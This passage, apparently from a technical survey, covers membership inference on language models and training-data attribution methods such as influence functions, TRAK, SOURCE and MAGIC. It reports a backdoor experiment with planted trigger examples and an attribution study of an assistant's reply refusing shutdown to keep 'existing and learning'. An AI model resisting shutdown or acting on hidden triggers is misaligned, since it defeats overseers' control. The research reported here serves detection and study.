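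When models of every size were trained on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack. This also fits the formula, since the number of parameters rises while n stays fixed. A larger model therefore need not reveal more about its training data if its developer adds enough fresh text.

When only the dataset size varied, from 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC for models with 140 million parameters trained for one epoch peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes. The decline on large datasets would be expected if later training dilutes earlier traces. The AUC was probably low on small datasets because the models had trained so little. With 128 texts per batch, 50,000 texts provide only about 390 updates, which may be too few for a model to learn much about any particular text.

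### Verdicts that change with the order of the data

An attack's AUC can stay stable across models while its verdicts on individual texts change. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 models with 302 million parameters on the same 500,000 texts, changing only their order, and attacked them all with the same reference models. The AUC was always close to 0.752. But at a 2% false-positive rate, the verdicts across the 127 models were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips for about 18% of members and only 0.03% of non-members.

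An unstable verdict can still be informative. If an attack flags a text in half of the models that trained on it and in almost none of the others, a flag is strong evidence of membership, but a missing flag means little. Hayes and colleagues plot an example where the losses of models that trained on the text overlap heavily with the losses of models that didn't, so the attack would probably flag that text fairly often whether or not a model trained on it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's ranking of examples is informative overall but unstable among the very highest scores. It recommends using LiRA to rank examples by risk, not to pick out a few members from a single run.

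### Why late texts stood out here but not in OLMo 2

Part of this instability may come from when the model trained on each text. In the one-epoch run of a 140-million-parameter model, LiRA identified texts from the end of training more reliably than earlier ones, and longer texts also tended to be easier to identify. But in OLMo's mid-training stage, early and late documents left almost equal traces in the finished model.

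The learning rates plausibly explain this. OLMo's fell to zero, while Hayes and colleagues lowered theirs only to a tenth of its peak. The last texts in their run therefore still caused sizable updates, and almost no training followed to erase them.

The effect of early texts also had more time to fade. The run had about 55,000 updates, and its peak learning rate was four times OLMo's. By the weight decay formula, even without conflicting updates, only about 40% of an update from the beginning would have remained, compared with about 93% in OLMo's mid-training. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require training the same model under both schedules. The studies also used different measures. Hayes and colleagues recorded how often LiRA was right, while Banaei and colleagues recorded the average change in loss.

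### Larger models and fine-tuned models

Running LiRA on a model with tens of billions of parameters requires training many models of that size, so the evidence at that scale comes from weaker attacks. Shi and colleagues tested 15 attacks that need neither a reference model nor labeled examples on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The zlib attack, one of the oldest and simplest, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. Among the attacks that worked reasonably well, average AUC rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, then only 0.01 more at 32 billion.

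Most of that increase came from mid-training data. On pretraining text, the average AUC across all attacks rose only from 0.54 for the smallest model to 0.57 for the largest. Three sets of curated math problems and solutions were far easier to detect than anything else. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on these sets and 0.59 on the remaining data. On one of these sets, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, the zlib attack reached 0.99 against the largest OLMo 2 model and 1.00 against the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

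Repetition does not obviously explain the difference. Ordinary web pages in the benchmark appeared about nine times each in the training data and had an AUC of 0.62, while the solutions in one of the math sets appeared about 1.5 times each and had an AUC of 0.74. The count may miss reworded versions of problems, which developers often generate to enlarge math datasets. If so, some of the signal could come from training on those versions rather than on the original problem.

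Membership in the fine-tuning data is easier to detect when the model from before fine-tuning is available as a reference. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The attack masks the tokens the model is least sure about and compares how well the model predicts them before and after fine-tuning. The average AUC was 0.902 for LLaDA and 0.942 for Dream. Without the earlier checkpoint, it was 0.609 and 0.638, similar to what Shi and colleagues found for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data.

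An earlier checkpoint was much less useful for OLMo's mid-training, where it gave an AUC of 0.603. Fine-tuning usually involves far less data, often with several passes over it, so each example probably accounts for more of the difference between the two models.

### Members that a model cannot recite

LiRA's strongest detections were mostly texts that the model could not reproduce. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for a model with 140 million parameters, 713 of which were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The text with the highest probability, about 0.0067, was a member, and an investigator would need about 150 attempts on average to extract it. For most of the texts, both members and non-members, the probability was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower.

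A model can recite a passage only if its loss on the passage is very low, whereas membership inference depends on how much training on the passage changed the loss. If training on the Skerrow page lowers the loss on 50 tokens about the ferry from 3.00 to 2.90 nats per token, those tokens become about 150 times more probable. That could be clear evidence of membership if the loss varied little between runs, yet the model would still produce the tokens exactly only about once in 10⁶³ attempts. The loss on 50 tokens of the poem might be 0.05 nats per token whether or not the model was trained on the page. The model would then recite them about 8% of the time, but the recital would not be evidence that the page was in the training set.

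Treating "memorization" as one quantity is therefore misleading, because recitation of training data and evidence of membership can change differently with model size or training length. A developer who stops a model from reciting its training data may leave the evidence of membership intact. Claims about how memorization changes need to specify which of the two was measured.

### Pooling evidence over a dataset

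Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained on a collection rather than on a particular document. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, start with texts from the suspect collection and comparable texts that the model cannot have seen. They calculate 52 membership scores for each text and fit a linear model to find which scores best separate the two groups. They then apply the linear model to texts left out of the fitting and test whether the two groups still differ. They tried this on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 1,000 texts from each group. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, similarly combine scores from paragraphs to judge whether documents and whole datasets were used in training.

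The method requires access to the model's loss and a set of private, unseen texts from the same distribution as the suspect texts. Matching the distributions is hard, and even a small mismatch can produce a false accusation. For example, the model may have seen neither group, but the suspect texts may score a tenth of a standard deviation higher because they are slightly easier to predict. The AUC for distinguishing individual texts would be only 0.53, but with 1,000 texts in each group, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would raise a false alarm about 72% of the time.

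A difference of that size is larger than the whole membership signal in OLMo 2's plain loss, where an AUC of 0.519 corresponds to about 0.07 standard deviations. Dataset inference with weak scores therefore needs groups that match extremely closely. A good reference model makes small mismatches less serious because it recovers a signal about ten times as large.

Models trained on unrelated data are too easy a test of whether a detection method gives false positives. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses a harder test. It splits a dataset in half at random, trains a model on one half, and checks whether the method wrongly flags the other half as training data. Publishers could prepare for disputes over whether a model was trained on their texts by choosing at random, before publication, which of several similar texts to release and which to keep private. The private texts would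 then differ from the published ones only by chance.

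## How influence functions work and how training length affects their accuracy

Without retraining the model, influence functions can estimate whether it would give a different ferry time if the Skerrow page had not been in its training data. Even a perfect membership test would not show this. Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, so their accuracy depends on how long training lasted.

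### Deriving the influence of one example

Suppose a model's parameters θ minimize the average loss J over n training examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

As ε changes, the minimum moves so that this sum stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

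H × (dθ/dε) + g = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the same curvature matrix as in the formula for self-influence, also called the Hessian. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, which gives the shift of about H⁻¹g/n behind that formula. If g_q is the gradient of the loss on some query, such as a question about the ferry, removing z changes that loss by about

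g_qᵀH⁻¹g / n

A positive value means that the model would do worse on the query without z.

The estimate is very good for simple models. In the earlier example, where the model w is the mean of the n examples, the formula predicts a shift of (w − z)/n, while the true shift is (w − z)/(n − 1). With 1,000 examples, the estimate is 0.1% too small.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian H of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Iterative methods such as LiSSA avoid storing it by approximating H⁻¹g through repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead approximates H itself, treating each layer separately and using two much smaller matrices per layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs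 has a Hessian of about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 17 million each.

A neural network's Hessian may also have negative curvature, or it may have no inverse because some directions in parameter space are flat. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature for the usual losses, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature σ, the estimate then multiplies the gradient by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ, which keeps flat directions from producing enormous values.

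TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, reducing millions of numbers to k numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. It then treats the network as a logistic regression on these short vectors. If φᵢ is the vector for training example i and pᵢ is the probability the model gives its correct label, the score is

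φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where φ_q is the query's vector and Φ stacks the vectors of all training examples. TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then sets small scores to zero.

### Scoring an attribution method

Park and colleagues also defined the linear datamodeling score, now the standard measure of how well an attribution method predicts retraining. To compute it, researchers

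1. draw many random subsets of the training data, often half its size,
2. retrain the model on each subset and record its output on a query,
3. predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset, and
4. calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average it over many queries.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order, and a score near 0 means it does no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five models on each. By this measure, TRAK roughly matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. Datamodels fit a linear predictor to the results of up to tens of thousands of training runs.

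A good score does not guarantee that the top-ranked document affects the behavior. Each subset omits many examples at once, so the score mostly measures how well the method predicts their combined effect. A complementary test is to remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model, and check whether the behavior changes.

### Early failures on deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of removing single training examples and continuing training from the finished model. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. Widening the hidden layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

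Larger image classifiers gave less consistent results. The table shows rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, computed over the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
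| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay improved the influence estimates for every network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for two of the four networks were better without it. For one small network, the estimates also got worse when weight decay was too strong.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15, but the retraining results may have been unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two epochs with no images removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing a single image, so they suggested testing groups of examples instead.

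### Five reasons for the mismatch

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates were often accurate, but for a different quantity. They split the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap arises because retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from continuing at the finished model, and influence functions describe only the neighborhood of the finished model.
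2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped before reaching a minimum. Further training then changes the model even if nobody removes an example.
4. Linearization error comes from using a straight line to predict the effect of a full removal.
5. Solver error comes from calculating H⁻¹g only approximately.

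The first three parts were the largest in every neural network tested. For a small language model trained for 10 epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest part.

Influence functions instead approximate the result of a small adjustment to the finished model. The adjustment raises the loss on z while keeping the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the Skerrow page, this would mean making the finished model slightly worse at predicting the page while changing everything else as little as possible.

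The next table shows how well influence estimates on MNIST correlated with the change in test loss under three ways of removing an example.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

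They removed only 20 examples per network, so most of the correlations in the first two columns are hard to distinguish from zero. The match with the PBRF is much clearer, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

Training for more epochs reduced the non-convergence gap, as expected. Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts, because it makes the loss more like a bowl with a single minimum. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error and also widened the warm-start gap. There was no strong relationship with depth, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found. Wider networks had less linearization error.

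The reply convincingly explains the poor correlations, and the PBRF is useful for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. It is less helpful to an investigator who wants to know how the model would have turned out if a document had never been in the training set, because the answer depends on the whole training run and the PBRF describes only models close to the finished one.

### Following an example through training

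Some methods use the parameters' path through training. The simplest, TracIn, takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient at several checkpoints and multiplies each by the learning rate. It adds up the results to estimate how much the example's updates lowered the loss on the query. TracIn needs no Hessian, but it ignores how later training changes the effect of earlier updates.

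Unrolled differentiation includes those later changes. If an example shifts the parameters in a direction with curvature σ, each later step with learning rate η multiplies that shift by about 1 − ησ. The example's effect therefore fades faster in directions with higher curvature. Exact unrolling requires storing or recomputing the whole training run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes SOURCE, an approximation that takes less computation. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one.

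In a segment of K steps over n examples, the total shift that one example causes in a direction with curvature σ is then approximately its gradient times

(1/n) × (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

This formula gives different results for the two ways to train longer. The table compares a 100-step run with two 1,000-step runs, all at a learning rate of 0.1. One longer run makes ten times as many passes over the same examples, and the other makes the same number of passes over ten times as many examples. The values are relative to 1/n for the short run.

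| Curvature σ | 100 steps | 1,000 steps, same data | 1,000 steps, ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 63.2 | 6.3 |

Training for more passes over the same data increases an example's influence mainly in directions where the loss is flat and the effects of repeated exposures accumulate, while adding fresh data reduces it mainly in steep directions, where the other examples pull the parameters back.

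The formula can also guide the choice of damping. With λ = 1/(ηK), the expression 1/(σ + λ) behaves similarly to the formula, giving 0.9, 5.0 and 9.1 for the short run. Longer training therefore calls for less damping. Using the same damping for an early checkpoint and a late one amounts to assuming that both trained for the same length of time.

SOURCE outperformed the other methods in settings where influence functions should do poorly. In networks trained for only three epochs, SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score, and influence functions scored below TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on models trained closer to convergence. SOURCE also did best on networks trained on one dataset and then another, because it can treat each stage as a separate segment. With six checkpoints, it required about six times as much computation as influence functions. Every method's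 score fell sharply when the test removed only one example.

With enough training, the path-based calculation (unrolled differentiation) and the influence function can converge. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a run settles at a local minimum as the learning rate shrinks, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function plus a component in perfectly flat directions. The proof does not require a convex loss. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training. A large language model that makes one pass over its data may never get close enough to a minimum for the proof to apply.

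### When a model fits its training data almost perfectly

A different problem with longer training on the same data is that the gradients on the training examples can almost vanish. In logistic regression, if the model gives an example's correct label a probability of p, the size of the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, and the example's contribution to the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p). Raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore makes the gradient 100 times smaller.

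Suppose p rises for all training examples together. The table shows the estimated shift, without the factor 1/n, in a direction where the examples' features have an average squared size of 1.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 1 − p | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Curvature, p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Estimated shift without damping | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Estimated shift with damping of 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

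Without damping, the gradient and curvature shrink together and the estimate barely changes. With damping of 0.01, the estimate falls by a factor of eleven, because the damping is now ten times as large as the curvature. As the curvature shrinks further, the damped inverse Hessian approaches the constant 1/λ, and the influence function does little more than compare gradients. A fall in estimated influence late in training may therefore come from the damping rather than from a change in the example's effect.

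Influence estimates can also be too small for an example that largely determines the model's prediction on itself, as a memorized rare example can. This happens because training on the example has already reduced the model's error on it. Park and colleagues started from the standard formula for logistic regression, which corrects for this by dividing the estimate by 1 − h, where h, the leverage, measures how strongly the example affects the model's prediction on it. With h = 0.9, the effect of removing the example is about ten times the uncorrected estimate. Their method, TRAK, omits the correction because it made little difference in their experiments. That result is plausible when each example has little effect on its own prediction, but it may not hold for a model that has memorized many unusual examples. Methods that use earlier checkpoints may do better on such examples, since they can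 record an example's gradient before the model has fitted it.

Influence estimates also depend on which model output they measure. If the query's correct answer has a probability of 0.999, reducing its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1 raises the loss by less than 0.002 nats. At a probability of 0.9, the same reduction raises the loss by 0.16 nats. TRAK measures changes in the log-odds, which makes effects on confident predictions easier to see.

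### Exact differentiation through a training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of every training example, working backward through every training step. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained the models, and compared their losses with the predicted ones. The linear datamodeling score, which measures the correlation between the two, was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. The score was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, when it was fine-tuned on instructions, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

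These results show that good scores are possible on neural networks, but they depend on favorable conditions. The initial parameters and the order of the data have to be fixed. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, although developers can often modify them to be. An outside investigator would need the developer's complete training setup, and probably could not make a finished run smooth if it wasn't already.

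Each query also needs its own backward pass, which takes about as much compute as training the model, according to Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They reduce the number of passes by using each one to calculate the influences on a weighted combination of queries. Their two methods choose a small set of combinations and use them to estimate the influences on each query. MAGE is designed to recover the influence values, while SPELL is designed to predict the results of retraining. Each outperformed the available alternatives at its own task on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. The methods reduce the compute needed to study many queries, but tracing a single output still takes about as much as a training run.

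### Randomness between runs

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives different results, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples vary. Ilyas and Engstrom split an attribution method's average squared error into two parts:

(prediction − average outcome over runs)² + variance between runs

A better method can reduce only the first part. MAGIC removes the second part by fixing all the random choices in training, so it predicts how one particular run would have changed. Someone investigating an existing model wants that prediction, but a developer deciding which documents to leave out of the next model cares more about the average over many runs.

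Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should describe how an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes. In a simple regression task, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that measures only the change in the average could miss the second point. This could matter for safety if an example makes a rare dangerous behavior more likely in some runs while leaving typical behavior almost unchanged.

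They also describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. Suppose that removing a document raises the average loss on a query by 0.01 nats, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 1,200 runs with the document and 1,200 without it. A low correlation based on a few retrained models may therefore reflect the noise more than the quality of the influence estimate.

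### Estimation error and different questions

Two attribution methods can disagree because at least one of them is inaccurate, or because they estimate different things. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, studied only the first cause, estimation error. They defined the target as the change in a model's output after removing one example and retraining to the minimum, then measured the error from each of TRAK's approximations. Treating the network as linear produced errors as large as the influence itself. The shortcut for leaving out one example added very little error. The random projection could make the estimates much less accurate if it kept too few dimensions.

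Projecting d parameters down to k dimensions multiplies the influence of a closely related example by about k/d, but that of an unrelated example by only about √(k/d). A small projection therefore makes the two harder to tell apart. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of influence for related examples by the 95th percentile for unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are clearly separated.

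| Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After treating the network as linear | 1.49 |
| TRAK, keeping 75% of the dimensions | 1.42 |
| TRAK, keeping 50% | 1.11 |
| TRAK, keeping 25% | 0.89 |
| TRAK, keeping 10% | 0.42 |

TRAK can pick out examples with a large influence even when it gets the exact ranking wrong. However, the main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, and the simulation used the query itself as the "related" example, which is the easiest case. For a model with a billion parameters, even 10% would be 100 million dimensions, far too many for practical use, so it is unclear how well TRAK can separate high-influence examples from the rest in large language models.

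Differences in what the methods estimate can be just as important. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that any claim about influence involves three choices: the behavior to measure, the change to the training data, and the training that follows the change. They tested these choices on a logistic regression model, where they could calculate the effects accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of one extra training step gave almost the same order as using five steps. But the one-step ranking was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which describes the effect of training to a new minimum. Each ranking was correct for the training process it described, so more accurate calculation would not have made them agree.

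The choice of which behavior to trace also changed the results for a large model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on science questions. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that did not match the question. Methods that measured the model's preference for a particular answer found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but the same methods scored only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation. For mismatched explanations, a simple gradient comparison did better with the explanation loss (0.60) than with the answer preference (0.24).

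In another test, they planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. TracIn's average precision at finding these examples was 0.48 when it measured the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when it measured the model's score for the planted answer. They then removed the 10% of the training data that the second version ranked highest and retrained the model, which cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

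## Which data is influential at different training stages and model sizes

A training document can help a model with a task early in training and hurt it later, and the documents that most affect a small model may differ from those that most affect a large one. Researchers have measured both effects, using several definitions of influence.

### Influence as a covariance of losses

Standard influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum, so they suit a checkpoint from the middle of training poorly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use a version that works at any checkpoint. Instead of a single set of parameters, they consider a cloud of nearby settings, in which settings with lower training loss count for more. Giving example i slightly more weight in training shifts the cloud toward settings that predict i well. The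 average loss on another text j then changes at a rate of

−Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

where the covariance is over the settings in the cloud. If settings that do well on i also tend to do well on j, the covariance is positive, and more weight on i helps the model predict j. If they tend to do badly on j, more weight on i hurts. To estimate the covariance, the researchers start at a checkpoint, take many small noisy training steps with a pull back toward the start, and record the losses as they go. This avoids inverting the Hessian, although the strength of the pull is a choice much like damping.

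Now suppose the model is moving from one way of predicting text to another. Midway through, the cloud covers both solutions, and the total covariance is

average covariance within each solution + π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on i) × (difference in loss on j)

where π is the new solution's share of the cloud and the differences are between the two solutions. If the new solution lowers the loss on i by 0.5 nats and on j by 0.4, the second term is 0.05 when the cloud is evenly split. It is only about 0.01 when the new solution has 5% of the cloud, and zero once the transition is over. Influence can therefore peak during a transition. If the new solution instead raises the loss on j by 0.4, the term is −0.05, which would outweigh a covariance of 0.02 within each solution and reverse the sign.

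This theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner. Lee and colleagues say a gap remains between that learner and ordinary gradient training, so the case for the theory depends on experiments.

### When "dog" helps "sparrow"

The first experiment used a tiny network that learned 15 features of eight living things. Such a network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, putting more weight on "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". When it moved on to telling mammals from birds, the same change made "sparrow" harder to learn. A plausible explanation is that "dog" is good evidence about what animals share but misleading evidence about how birds differ from mammals. Influence peaked when the network began to separate two groups.

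Lee and colleagues then retrained the network without "dog" and tracked the loss on the other items throughout training. The loss rose and fell in a similar pattern. They had picked the sampling settings that best matched retraining, so this agreement is not a fully independent test. However, a separate calculation from the network's known equations gave the same pattern.

The researchers also removed "dog" for just 100 epochs, starting at different points in training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier. They measured the loss only while "dog" was missing, so the experiment shows when "dog" matters to learning, but not whether the finished network would have been different.

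### The same effect in small language models

Lee and colleagues measured influence between kinds of token in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but the relationship soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Induction tokens complete a pattern from earlier in the text, as when a model that has read "Jimmie Nicol" sees "Jimmie" again and predicts "Nicol". Their influence on one another began to grow around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined, which matches earlier work on when Pythia models learn to complete such patterns.

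The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model several times, with the same starting parameters and data order. In each run they multiplied the weight of induction tokens by four during a different 500-step window. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the skill or prevented it from developing properly. With extra weight after step 4,000, the model learned the skill as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 without intervention. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result shows that the same data can have opposite effects at different times in training.

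Methods such as TracIn add up an example's effects over training, so a document that helps early and hurts later may have a total close to zero even though it affected the model both times. An investigator still wants this total when asking how the finished model would differ without the document, but it is less useful for explaining why a skill appeared when it did.

### Which text moves a model toward its final parameters

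A different approach ignores behavior altogether. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score each training step by how much closer it brings the parameters to their final values:

contribution = (squared distance before the step) − (squared distance after it)

If the parameters are 10 units from their final values, a step of length 1 straight toward them scores 100 − 81 = 19, while a step of length 1 at a right angle scores 100 − 101 = −1. The researchers divide each step's score among the examples in the batch according to their gradients. They applied this method to 18 training runs: six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 12 more runs that varied the starting parameters, the data order or both.

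In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution was highest around step 40,000 of 143,000. Part of the decline late in training follows from the measure itself, because a model near its final parameters can't move much closer to them. The share of examples that moved the model away from its final parameters was at most about 1% for most of the first half of training, and reached 8% to 10% near the end. In the middle of training, the fifth of examples that were hardest to predict went from about 20% of the total contribution to 25%.

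Early in training, the lowest-scoring examples often came from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), while later they more often came from books and literature. STEM text became more common among the highest-scoring examples as training continued.

This shift from literature to STEM does not appear consistently across model sizes or influence scores. The pattern among low-scoring examples holds for models with 410 million parameters or more, but in the two smallest models the STEM share of low-scoring examples rose toward the end. Among high-scoring examples, the direction of change is not the same across all six sizes. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. When they used a TracIn-style score, which measures the effect on held-out text from a chosen subject, the results depended heavily on the subject and did not consistently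 show the shift.

The early results are also the least certain. Public checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treat every example in an interval as if the model had seen it at the start of that interval. To check this approximation, they retrained parts of the smallest model and saved a checkpoint at every step. The approximation is least accurate early in training, when the model changes fastest. The correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.62 for an interval starting at step 1,000, 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000.

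The ranking of influential examples also depends on which checkpoint is used as the endpoint. When Nishida and colleagues measured progress toward the checkpoint at step 30,000 instead of the final one, the new ranking had a correlation of −0.55 with the original. An example that moves a model closer to one checkpoint can move it further from another.

### Which text affects the final loss

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) examines how the finished model's loss would change if one example were removed from a single training step and the data in all other steps stayed the same. Its version of unrolled differentiation works backward from the end of the run and stores a compressed vector for each example, so later queries take little compute.

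They applied it to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that they trained on 1% of the Pile, a public text collection. Training examples' influence on held-out text was very high briefly at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose steadily until the end. They attribute the early peak to large gradients at that stage. The influence of late examples is higher because fewer examples come after them to reduce it.

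This looks like the reverse of the mid-training peak that Nishida and colleagues found, but the two quantities differ. A step can move the parameters a long way in a direction that barely affects the loss. Wang and colleagues also divide each score by the learning rate, so their curve shows an example's influence per unit of learning rate, while the contribution measure includes the size of the step.

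In this calculation, documents compete because an example's influence starts at its own training step and each later example with a similar gradient reduces it. Suppose each exposure to a fact closes half of the remaining gap between the model's prediction and the truth. As a share of the original gap, removing the only copy of the fact widens the final gap by 50%, removing one of two copies widens it by 25%, and removing one of five widens it by about 3%. Each copy matters less when there are more of them, even though the model has forgotten nothing, because the remaining copies provide the same information.

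After repeated passes over the training data, a document can again become the strongest influence on itself. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and looked for the training texts with the most influence on a passage about a military video game, which was also in the training data. After one epoch, a text about the history of war ranked first, but after the second and third epochs, the passage itself did. This is one example, but it fits the evidence that repetition strengthens a text's effect on its own loss.

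Two checks support the method. In a small image classifier, its scores correlated well with the results of retraining, while influence functions did poorly. For the Pythia model, selecting better-matched training data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. Selecting it only at the start, for less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit. However, the calculation assumes plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

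### From shared words to shared themes

The best-known evidence on model size comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which used EK-FAC to search for influential pretraining text in models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying it wants to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with the reply, but few were related to it in meaning. One was a news article about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer seems lonely and asks its crew to stay.

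Other examples showed the same trend. For a math word problem, the most influential training sequence for the smaller model merely shared the word "clip" with it, while the one for the largest model explained how to solve a similar problem. Anthropic also reports that the original English sequences' influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown exchange grew considerably with model size. The abstraction had limits, because reversing the order of the key phrases in a training sequence reduced its influence to almost nothing.

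Searching for matching words could therefore miss more of the important documents as models grow. The evidence for this is mostly striking examples. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and their estimates describe small adjustments to the finished model instead of full retraining. They also analyzed pretrained models, but the shutdown reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, so the results do not show what fine-tuning contributed.

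### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

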